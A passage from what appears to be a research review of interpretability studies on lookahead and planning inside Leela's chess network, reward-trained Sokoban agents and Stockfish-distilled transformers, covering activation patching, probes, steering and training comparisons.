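T82 was trained on self-play games from an earlier Leela network. Like AlphaZero, it learned to predict visit shares with its policy output and game results with its value output. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the search that produced each set of shares stopped once further visits barely changed them. The shares cover only the first move of each line, so the targets never specified the third move. If T82 represents third moves, that is because doing so helped it predict first moves or results.

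### Puzzles that a weak network can't solve

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has one winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides, which had to be at least three moves long. They ran a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, and discarded any puzzle where it gave one of the solver's moves more than 10% probability or the opponent's reply less than 50%. They also discarded puzzles where T82 gave any of the solver's moves less than 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In these, the right moves are hard to find by simple rules but T82 finds them, and the opponent has one obvious reply.

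This filter makes lookahead easier to detect, but the results apply only to unusually tactical positions that T82 gets right. The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing the piece. The effects below are generally weaker in the other 17%.

### From the third move's square to the first

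Jenner and colleagues measured each patch's effect as the change in the log odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In the early layers, the square that differed between the original and corrupted positions necessarily mattered most. In the middle layers, the third move's landing square mattered most, and in the late layers, the first move's landing square did.

At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among the squares outside these three groups averaged 0.55, enough to reduce it from 50% to 37%. This comparison is demanding because the third move's square was chosen in advance, while the other figure uses the largest effect among about 61 squares.

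The policy output scores each move using only that move's squares, so the information has to get from the third move's square to the first move's square. Attention heads transfer information between squares. Each layer of T82 has 24 heads, each with a 64-by-64 table of weights that sets how much every square receives from every other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one by one, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's.

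They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would take a move from 50% to 18%. Zeroing all of the head's other 4,095 weights at once had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such weights, so a large effect from one of them is striking. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, though, so T82 presumably has other ways of moving the information.

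A further experiment tested whether the network computes what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues inspected T82's heads and found many whose weights follow the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, rook heads could carry information about the rook from h4 to the squares it would attack. The researchers blocked the information leaving h4 through these heads, except to the square the rook came from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. They did the same for all puzzles with more than three moves, using the heads that matched the piece moved. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads of other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

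This is the best evidence in the 2024 study that T82 does more than mark important squares. A rule such as "h4 is a good square for a rook" would explain why h4 matters, but it wouldn't obviously explain why the network needs to pass on what a rook on h4 would attack.

By contrast, patching the square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no unusual effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the first move's square. The researchers suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter much, or that removing the opponent's best reply from the computation doesn't make the first move look worse.

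### Reading the third move with a probe

L12H12 computes its weights by comparing the activations on two squares, and Jenner and colleagues built their probe to work the same way. The probe receives the landing square of the first move, compares its activations with those of every square on the board, and predicts that the best match is the landing square of the third move. A similar probe then predicts which square the piece comes from. They trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest.

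After layer 12, the probe found the third move's landing square in 92% of the test puzzles. On a copy of T82 with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15%. Guessing among 64 squares would give under 2%, so even a random network preserves some information the probe can use, such as where the pieces stand. The other 77 percentage points depend on what T82 learned in training.

The random network is an easy baseline to beat, though. A trained network with good heuristics and no lookahead might also score far above 15%, because it would have learned which squares around a king are weak. Probing the small network that fails these puzzles would have been a more informative comparison. The 92% is persuasive mainly because zeroing weights and patching both indicate that the same squares matter.

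All of these experiments follow one line of play, so they are evidence of lookahead and not of search.

### Longer lines

Cruz used the same network and extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The data included 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, the first and second moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In a 122 puzzle, the second and third moves share a square, and in a 123 puzzle, all three squares differ. This sorting shows that T82 does not use the same mechanism for every line. In 112 puzzles, patching L12H12 lowers the log odds by 0.73 on average, the largest effect of any head in three-move puzzles. L12H12 has a weaker effect in the other groups, and no head has a strong effect in 123 and 122 puzzles.

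For lines of the form 1123456, where only the first two moves share a square, the probe's accuracy falls with each later move of the player. For the seventh move, its accuracy is only slightly higher than on a random network, and patching that move's square has a small effect. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of T82's lookahead. "Up to seven moves" is therefore accurate as an outer bound, but most of the evidence concerns the third and fifth moves.

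Patching the fifth move's landing square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a moderate one in 11234 and almost none in 11233. The last three moves explain this order. The square of the final move matters a lot if the opponent captures on the square where the player's previous move landed and the player then moves somewhere else, but it barely matters if the player recaptures on the square of the opponent's reply. The same order holds for the third move in three-move puzzles, and L12H12 follows it too, with some exceptions. In 11223 puzzles, this head also carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's.

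Cruz takes this as a sign that T82 reuses one mechanism at different depths, as a general lookahead procedure would. But some other findings suggest specialization. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't.

### Two lines at once

To test for alternatives, Cruz needed positions where T82 gives two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. T82 also had to give at least 70% to each of the next two moves in both lines. The lines could not end in mate, and their first and third moves had to land on four different squares. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

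If the two lines are called A and B, patching the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. This is weak evidence of lookahead, because the patch damages a move that competes with A's. Stronger evidence comes from patching the square of B's third move, which also often raised the odds of A's first move. So T82 gives B's first move some of its probability because of what comes later in line B, even in positions where it may end up playing A. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, partly because the probability was split between two moves.

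This may not count as comparing lines, because the softmax at the end of the network could produce the effect by itself. For example, if moves A and B each have a probability of 45% and the remaining moves share 10%, a patch that only lowers B's logit by 1 raises A to 63%. T82 could therefore look ahead along each line separately and score each first move, with only the softmax comparing the scores. Cruz found that L12H12 carries information within each line and not between lines, which fits this account.

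Scoring two lines by their consequences and comparing them at the output could generously be called a very small search. It is very different from the procedure that produced T82's targets, which moves the next simulations to other lines when one line gives a poor result. Nothing in these experiments shows T82 dropping a line halfway or choosing what to examine next.

### The multi-move pattern objection

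One critic of the 2024 study argued that all of its evidence also fits a network that has learned multi-move patterns, which take into account where pieces will have to move later for a tactic to work. A network that recognises such a pattern would store something important on h4 without calculating anything. The critic's distinction is that an algorithm generalizes to unfamiliar inputs, while a network that relies on patterns has to be trained on many versions of each one before it learns which details matter.

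The critic tested this with chess problems, which composers design to be hard to guess and which look unlike ordinary games. From about 194,000 problems on a German website, the critic kept 1,895 that followed normal rules and had only one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela's policy found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895.

Longer mates were easier for the network, on the whole, but they should be harder if it found these moves by calculating to the mate. If it were calculating, the value output should also show a likely win whenever the policy finds the mating move. Instead, the predicted chance of winning was around 40% for the mates that Leela solved and 30% for those it didn't, regardless of the mate's length. When White was far behind in material, the prediction dropped to about zero even in problems where the policy had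 picked the winning move. The critic concluded that the network relies mostly on pattern recognition, but granted that a mixture of patterns and occasional lookahead would give the same results.

The research team replied that many of the critic's puzzles may be so hard that Leela finds the first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural even to a player who doesn't know why it wins. To avoid this, the 2024 study discarded puzzles that a weak network could solve. The critic had considered such a filter but worried that it would select the puzzles in advance for what weak networks can't do.

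The two sides partly agreed. The reply said that lookahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. As another test, the critic proposed retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both players cooperate to reach checkmate. A general lookahead procedure should carry over to them quickly, while patterns learned from normal games should be of little use. According to the reply, Leela would probably learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of its patterns, so the result would have been hard to interpret.

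Part of the disagreement is about words. If a "pattern" includes a representation of the rook arriving on h4, and the network gives up the knight because of it, then the network is looking ahead in the sense used here, however it came to do so. The rest of the disagreement is about how general the computation is, and Cruz's results are mixed. The reuse of L12H12 for the third and fifth moves looks like a general procedure, but the dependence on which squares coincide looks like a collection of learned cases. Cruz says the experiments can't settle whether T82 plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

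### Puzzles solved in the middle and lost at the end

Sandmann and colleagues examined which move T82 would play if it stopped early. They removed everything the later layers add and applied the policy output to what was left, a technique called the logit lens. In a tournament between the resulting players, strength rose from 351 Elo for the bare input to 993 after layer 5, then only to 1,117 by layer 11. The last three layers raised it to 2,268. The jump begins at layer 12, where L12H12 passes information to the first move's square. However, late layers might produce better moves in this test simply because the policy output was trained on the last layer's output.

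The network solved many puzzles in a middle layer but not at the output. One is a mate in two in which Black gives up the queen on b1, White recaptures, and a rook mates on a1. The queen sacrifice is the top move from layer 8 to layer 13, where its probability is 57%. In the final layer its probability falls to 35.99%, and a quiet pawn move ranks first with 36.12%.

The researchers applied nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues but kept puzzles where the right move ranked first at some layer but not at the last. They also required T82 to give more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once the line had begun, to ensure that it could find the rest of the solution. This left 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles. The same filter gave 23,601 puzzles that T82 solved, so forgetting is common in this kind of position. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and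 in 68.3% T82 plays a quiet move instead.

They then repeated the lookahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles:

| Test | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most important square in the middle layers | third move's landing square | third move's landing square |
| Best accuracy of the probe for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| T82's predicted chance of winning before the right move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
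| T82's predicted chance of winning after it | 75.6% | 88.6% |

Zeroing the one important weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the forgotten puzzles. By the researchers' criterion, patching showed lookahead in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles. So the mechanism still worked in these puzzles, although its effects were somewhat smaller than in solved ones.

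It is less certain that lookahead found the right move in each case. Sandmann and colleagues took the 2,068 puzzles in which patching showed lookahead and the right move still led at layer 13, and cut the important weight. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of them, and in 44.4% when they also cut the corresponding weight in a second head. These figures are lower bounds on the share of puzzles in which lookahead found the move, because the information can travel by other routes. In the remaining puzzles, however, a heuristic could have ranked the move first.

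T82's predicted chances of winning also bear on the critic's test. In Lichess puzzles, they are 41 percentage points higher in positions it solves than in positions it forgets, whereas the critic found a difference of about 10 points in composed problems. This supports the reply that composed problems are a poor sample of what the network does well, though solved and forgotten puzzles also differ in other ways. In the queen sacrifice puzzle, T82 put Black's chance of winning at 8.3% before the sacrifice and 99.3% after it, even though the sacrifice had been the policy's top move for six layers. A low predicted chance of winning is therefore weak evidence that the policy found its move without looking ahead.

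### Steering against caution

The final layer's feed-forward step seems to cause most of the forgetting, since 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles are still solved just before it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play explained the forgetting. They measured how the moves preferred at each layer would change the handwritten scores that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, gives to features such as king safety and threats. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats, while the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

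To test whether this preference causes the forgetting, they used 10,000 positions from ordinary games to compute the direction in activation space that makes T82 give more weight to the opponent's threats. They then pushed the layer 13 activations on all 64 squares in the opposite direction. They chose the strength of the push using a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. The same push recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the few that were in both sets. Pushes in random directions had much less effect.

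The result is good causal evidence that caution contributes to the override. It doesn't show that steering only uncovers answers T82 had already found. Among the general puzzles, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Making the network bolder helps with puzzles in general because many of their solutions are sacrifices. The researchers found that favouring captures and checks explains part of the direction's effect, but not all of it.

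### What the training target would have asked for

T82 was trained to match the search's visit shares, not to solve puzzles, so its final layer could have been correctly matching a search that also preferred the quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues ruled this out by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate T82's training data. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits.

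On average it put 93.1% of its visits on the right move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. T82's own final probability for it has a median of 15.9%. If such a position had come up in training, the gradient on the right move's logit would have been about 0.16 − 0.93 = −0.77, a strong push toward the answer that lookahead had already produced in the middle of the network. (T82 learned from searches guided by an earlier network, which might have put somewhat fewer visits on some of these moves.)

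In the forgotten puzzles, the final layer also moves T82's prediction further from the search target it was trained to match. The cross-entropy to that target rises from 1.72 at layer 13 to 2.22 at the output, and layer 13 is closer to the target in 77.5% of these puzzles. In the solved puzzles, the final layer cuts the cross-entropy from 1.03 to 0.52.

These numbers may explain why training left the override in place. The final layer helps by about 0.50 on a solved puzzle and hurts by about 0.51 on a forgotten one, so even if training used only these two kinds of puzzle, the layer would help on average as long as fewer than half were forgotten. About 27% are, and the forgotten positions probably never came up in training. If enough of them had, gradient descent could presumably have trained the final layer to favor caution only in the right positions. Whether a network uses its lookahead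 therefore depends on which positions it is trained on as well as on the quality of the target.

This result partly supports and partly weakens the argument that search targets make lookahead easier to learn. It rules out the possibility that the target itself discourages daring moves. But it also shows that a network can match the search on average, which is all the loss measures, and still have a heuristic that overrules lookahead in rare positions.

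When Leela plays as a full engine, search undoes most of the harm. The researchers measured how often the engine played the right move in the forgotten puzzles at different search budgets, using either the normal policy or the policy read from layer 13.

| Positions searched | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
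| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

The search succeeds because the value output usually indicates a win after the move is played. With 800 positions, the two policies are almost equally good.

### Without a reward-trained comparison

None of these studies includes a chess network trained on reward, so they don't show whether T82's lookahead comes from its search targets. Chess itself may be responsible, since Jenner and colleagues say it might favour lookahead to an unusual degree. The architecture may also help, because a network with one token per square and attention between any two squares has an obvious place to store a later move and a direct way to use it. Studying a transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations would not settle the question, because that network also learns from a search program.

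Even within T82, the network learned from game results as well as search targets. The value output was trained on those results, and it shares with the policy output the layers where all of these mechanisms were found. Lookahead helps predict who will win a sharp position, so training on results rewards it too. Training one copy of the network on visit shares alone and another on results alone would be a first step toward separating the effects of the two signals.

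Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles, which a network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output, in other Leela networks of various sizes, but all of these networks were trained with the same method. They argue that any network trained to do well on average, with or without search, can acquire habits that overrule its own computation. If so, a reward-trained chess network should forget puzzles too, and might do so more often, because it would rarely play the sacrifices that could correct those habits. Alternatively, its middle layers might not find the solutions at all.

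The studies also examined finished networks, so they don't show how much training T82 needed before lookahead appeared. A comparison of the two training methods on chess would have to use puzzles that both networks solve. The usual filter keeps only positions that the network being studied solves, and two networks of different strengths would solve different ones.

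## 2024–2026: Planning inside reward-trained Sokoban networks

Bush and colleagues applied a stricter test of planning to their reward-trained DRC agent than the chess studies used. It requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them, and act on them. They have good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them, but weaker evidence that it evaluates them. Evaluation is the condition that separates search from lookahead along a single line.

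### Reading a plan square by square

Because DRC's memory is laid out like the board, Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square. They defined two concepts for each square. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and "box push direction" is the direction in which the next box will leave it. Both can be up, down, left, right or never. If the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right and leave it there, the box's current square and the next one have the push direction "right". The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the level, so a probe that decodes them early is predicting the agent's behaviour.

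The smaller probes saw only the 32 numbers stored at one square in one layer. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could get a high accuracy by always giving that answer. To avoid this, the researchers used F1 scores, which are high only if the probe finds most of the squares with a given label and rarely gives that label to other squares. Averaging their scores over the five labels gives these results for the final layer:

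| Input to the probe | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations at one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board at one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations in a 3-by-3 patch | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Raw board in a 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Including the neighbouring squares improves the board probe a lot but the activation probe only a little, so the network stores most of the information in the activations at the square itself.

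The board baseline is easy to beat, as the random network was in the chess study. A linear probe on nine squares of the board can't capture much about a route, and a network with good heuristics might also predict where boxes usually go. The gap shows that the agent has computed something about its future moves, but not that the agent uses this information.

### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the agent uses what the probe detects, Bush and colleagues tried to steer it away from short routes by adding the probe's "never" vector to its activations at squares along them. They also added the vector for the direction of travel at one square of the long route. In some levels the agent had a choice of routes for its own walk to the boxes, and in others for pushing a box to its target. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

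In the final layer, this worked in 98.8% of attempts when the agent had to walk the long way, and in 80.6% when it had to push a box the long way. Vectors from random probes worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. The box result is more convincing because the 27.8% for walking averages five random probes with a standard deviation of 38 points, so some random vectors must have worked quite often.

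Part of the explanation may be that the "never" marks act like walls and the agent walks around them. Leaving out these marks reduced the success rate much more in the walking levels than in the box levels, where marking a single direction on the box's starting square was often enough. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probe also shows the rest of the long route filled in after four steps, although they had marked only its first square.

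A third set of levels gives better evidence, because the intervention improves the agent's play. In these levels, a corridor has a box and a target at its far end, and another target at its entrance with a second box beside it. Pushing the second box onto the entrance target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable. The agent fails all 200 levels if it has to move straight away, but solves the vast majority if it first stands still for a few steps. Bush and colleagues marked the entrance as a square that the agent would later step onto, as a plan to reach the far box would imply. With this mark, the agent solved levels it otherwise failed, without the extra time. Supplying the result of the lookahead therefore had a similar effect to giving the network time to compute it.

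The failure is different from the one in Leela's forgotten puzzles, because here the agent moves before the plan has reached the entrance.

### Forward from the boxes, backward from the targets

Applying the probe after every internal tick shows how a plan develops. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search. When both ends are known, two short searches usually cover fewer possibilities than one long one. This method suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets are all visible.

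Some plans also change in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, the first plan takes a box along the shortest route, through a corridor where it would cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the probe shows a longer route that avoids the corridor. In other levels, the early plan sends two boxes to the same target, then redirects one to a free target.

The evidence for these patterns is qualitative. The paper shows five examples of each, in levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, and doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary levels. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another route in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a better route, the plan changed in three examples but failed to change in two, where a search that kept comparing all routes would have switched. Bush and colleagues suspect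 that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops working on them.

Two measurements support part of the account. The researchers made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 levels, and the probe's predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 ticks. They also varied the length of the corridor in levels like the ones above. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with corridors of length 2, two extra steps for length 10 and three for length 14, as one would expect if a plan spreads backward along the corridor at a limited speed. The measurements don't show whether plans generally grow from both ends, or whether the network compares routes.

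The agent can also give itself this extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that DRC often "paces" in cycles at the start of a level, and that training encourages this. Each step slightly reduces the agent's reward, so by pacing it gives up some reward for more computation. Leela's policy network can't do this, because it chooses each move in a single pass.

### How the weights extend a path

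In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues studied a DRC that had trained for two billion steps. The network has three layers of 32 channels each, and every channel is a grid with one number per square. Rather than rely on probes, the researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. They found 20 channels that each represent pushing a box in one direction, ten that each represent the agent moving in one direction, and 29 that combine directions. They call these 59 "path channels". A high value at a square in a box-right channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right.

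They then removed the information that the path channels carried over from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could compute from a single screen. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels. The path channels therefore store most of the long-term plan.

The weights between these channels show how a plan grows. Leaving out the gates and limits on size, the update along one row of a box-right channel looks roughly like this:

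r(x) ← r(x) + w · r(x − 1) + w′ · r(x + 1)

Here r(x) is the channel's value at column x, and w and w′ are positive weights. If a box at x − 1 will go right, it will arrive at x, and the w term raises the value for pushing it right again. This extends a path forward from a box. The w′ term extends a path backward from a target, since a box that must be pushed right from x + 1 may have arrived there from x. Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights plan extension kernels. Other kernels connect different directions, so that a push to the right at one square can lead to a downward push at the next. These turning kernels are weaker, and paths run straight until something stops them.

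The process starts when kernels that read the screen activate a few squares around each box and target. The network adds negative values at walls and other places where a path must stop. Together, the kernels and negative values do part of what a model of the game would do, because they represent where a push sends a box and which pushes are impossible, although the network was never trained to predict the next position.

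This account also explains why the network struggles on larger boards. The same convolutional weights can run on them if a small classifier replaces the original output layers, but plans fade after 10 to 15 squares, presumably because the 10-by-10 training levels never required longer ones. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let the network solve a winding level at 40 by 40 squares that it had previously failed at 30 by 30. Larger factors made the plans unstable.

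A weak effect from a probe intervention may understate how much a network depends on its plan. Directly editing the path channels for boxes made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% when editing along a probe's direction. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

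### How a bad route disappears

The kernels that extend a path can also erase it. Suppose w and w′ are both 0.5, and the channel for a rightward path has a value of 0.6 on the square in front of a wall and −2 on the wall itself. The wall contributes 0.5 × (−2) = −1, so the value of the square in front falls to −0.4, ignoring the contribution from the square behind it. At the next update, that negative value lowers the value of the square behind, and the path fades back toward the last turn.

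Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in one 20-by-20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight because the straight kernels are stronger, then turned and hit a wall. Negative values spread back along the path to the junction, where the other branch became active and led to the box. When the researchers changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones, the network planned a route through the wall.

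They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making that square's value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold pushes more than about ten steps away, and in 48.9% for channels that hold nearer pushes. The lower figure is partly expected, because the near-term channels have another way to suppress a route.

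The network's near-term channels for different directions have negative connections to each other at the same square, so a slightly stronger direction weakens the others until only one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, only one was still active within two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels don't compete this way, so the network can store a later push in a different direction on the same square.

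This mechanism lets the network represent more than one route and choose between them before it acts. The network therefore meets the definition of search more clearly than Leela's network does, because a comparison at the final softmax could explain the evidence about alternative lines in Leela's network.

The path channels don't seem to contain any estimate of route length, even though every step reduces the reward. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two partial plans, one for a 13-square route and one for a 7-square route, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because that path reached the target with a higher activation. It normally chooses shorter routes because they connect to the target sooner.

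This affects whether the agent is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is, and that its path activations work partly as a learned value function. Their case depends on counting activation strength as an objective. Activation strength does decide between routes, and it rises near targets and falls near obstacles. But the same number is both the plan and its score, so it is hard to say what the network would be maximizing other than the strength of its own plan. The evidence that the network searches is better than the evidence that it has a separate objective.

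Much of the network also remains unexplained. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, works on another and then returns to the first, and they don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The circuit mostly explains how the network finds a route for one box, and it is less well understood how the network chooses the order in which to move the boxes, which is often the hard part of Sokoban.

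### When planning appears in training

These plans appear early in training, although the networks were never trained on search targets. Bush and colleagues found that most of the improvement in their probes' scores came within the first 50 million of 250 million steps, over the same period in which the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. This is only a correlation, since many abilities improve together early in training. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the connections that make directions compete were near zero until about 10 million steps and had the right signs by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The architecture may help, because all squares share the same weights and gradient descent has to learn how to extend a path by one square only once. Even a short extension can help move a box onto a target and earn a reward.

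### Without recurrence, and outside Sokoban

The best test of whether this kind of planning needs recurrence comes from a ResNet that Bush and colleagues trained on Sokoban, also with reward alone, for 250 million steps. It has 24 blocks of layers, each with its own weights, and no memory between actions. Using probes, they found both concepts in it. The probes' scores for box pushes rose until about the tenth block, and their scores for the agent's movement rose until about the sixteenth. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first plans where the boxes should go and then how the agent has to move.

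In the four levels shown, the ResNet's plans develop from block to block much as DRC's develop from tick to tick, and two of the plans are complete by the tenth block. The network apparently learned to repeat similar steps without shared weights to encourage it. This is consistent with Leela's network, which also has no recurrence.

The interventions on the ResNet are harder to interpret. They worked very well in the first block, where the probes were less accurate than in later ones. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a first plan there and refines it afterwards. But later blocks might also process such an early "never" mark as a wall, in which case the agent would go round it even though the intervention hadn't edited a plan.

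They also tested two other versions of DRC, each trained for 100 million steps. One runs a single layer nine times before each action, and the other runs nine different layers once. Both contained the two concepts, and interventions changed their behaviour. The first solved 84.9% of new levels and the second 94.2%, so a network can play well without repeating the same layer within a step, although both networks keep a memory between steps.

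All of these networks preserve the grid from input to final layer, and none of the experiments removed that feature. The probing studies didn't examine a network with a flat memory, the kind that did much worse in Guez and colleagues' tests. So recurrence probably matters less than having a place for each square and weights that connect neighbouring squares.

Evidence from a second game is limited. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a 13-by-13 maze while ghosts chase it. A probe had little success predicting the direction from which the agent would next enter each square. After some experimentation, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, and some probes could also predict the directions. The decoded paths were connected and often led toward a pill or a ghost that the agent could eat.

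The researchers call these results preliminary, and they didn't run interventions. They also tried the 16-step version after the first concept failed, which gave them more than one chance to find something. A shorter horizon makes sense in this game, because moving ghosts make a plan for the whole level useless. But a network could predict 16 steps ahead fairly well by learning its own habits in mazes, so without interventions this is only weak evidence of lookahead outside Sokoban.

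### DRC and MuZero in the same game

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four agents on Sokoban for 25 million steps each, including one that learns from search targets:

| Agent | Main signal for the policy | Computation before each action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | search results | 100 simulations in a learned model |
| Thinker | reward | a few rollouts in a learned model, which the agent chooses |
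| DRC(3,3) | reward | three layers, run three times, with memory |
| IMPALA | reward | one pass through a convolutional network, without memory |

The paper plots the solve rates as learning curves, and Thinker's is the highest. Bush and colleagues cite this comparison to support their statement that DRC outperforms MuZero in Sokoban. So at this early stage of training, search targets did not give MuZero an advantage over the best reward-trained agents, even though it also searched while playing. Thinker had to learn from reward how to use its model, but it still did better than MuZero, whose search was built in.

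The result is weak evidence about the two training signals, because the agents also differ in many other ways. MuZero and Thinker learn a model of the game, and this version of MuZero used the network that Thinker's designers had developed for that purpose. DRC has a memory shaped like the board. A budget of 25 million steps also favours whichever agent learns fastest at the start. MuZero's solve rate was measured with search, so it doesn't show how much the policy network had learned. Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero's network without search, but in a different set-up, so their result doesn't show this either.

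Chung and colleagues mainly studied whether an agent's internal computation makes its next five actions easier to predict. Given the most visited line of MuZero's search, a predictor got all five actions right in 87% of cases, up from 40% without it. The hidden activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately.

DRC probably has more of a plan than this result alone might suggest, given the later work on path channels. MuZero's line is already a list of moves, whereas the predictor had to learn how DRC's activations encode moves from at most 50,000 examples. The experiment measured how easy a plan is to read, and a plan that is hard to read can still control what the agent does.

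Chung and colleagues also classed IMPALA as a non-planning agent based on its typical behaviour, without examining its internals. Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with the same learning algorithm, and their results give some reason to doubt that label. If ordinary convolutional networks can learn to plan in Sokoban, a study that uses one as a control without lookahead may be comparing two networks that both look ahead.

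None of these studies trained one architecture separately on each signal and then examined both networks. Guez and colleagues came closest with a side experiment in which DRC learned to copy an expert, but they measured only its predictions. A direct test could train two copies of DRC on the same levels, one on reward and one on the visit shares of a tree search, and apply Bush and colleagues' methods to both as training progresses. Probe scores alone would not be enough because the labels come from each network's own later moves, so a network with more regular habits would be easier to predict even if it looked ahead less. The corridor levels would be a fairer test because the tempting push is wrong there whichever signal the network learned from.

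## 2024–2026: Supervised tests of whether copying an answer teaches search

Self-play complicates every result about the networks of AlphaZero and Leela, because a network influences both the positions in the training data and their targets. Since 2024, several groups have run a simpler test, in which a network learns to copy the labels that a fixed search program gives to a fixed set of positions.

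A fixed teacher helps to separate two explanations of why search targets might teach lookahead. If what matters is that the labels contain a search's results, a fixed teacher should be enough. But if the target has to stay only slightly ahead of the network, a fixed teacher might leave the network with heuristics instead of lookahead.

### Chess transformers trained on Stockfish

For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues collected 10 million human games from Lichess, containing about 530 million distinct positions. The chess engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion labels. The researchers trained three transformers to predict these estimates from a position and a move. To play, the program runs a transformer once for every legal move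 and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | no | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | no | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | no | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
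| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

On Lichess, the largest transformer reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. The labels give every forced mate a 100% chance of winning, so the network can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five and may switch between plans without finishing the game. To prevent this, Stockfish chose among the network's five best moves when the network and Stockfish both rated all five as certain wins.

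The largest transformer is about 400 Elo points weaker than its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a good approximation of Stockfish's search fits into a transformer but that "perfect distillation is still beyond reach". They don't know whether larger networks would close the gap.

### Move values, position values and best moves

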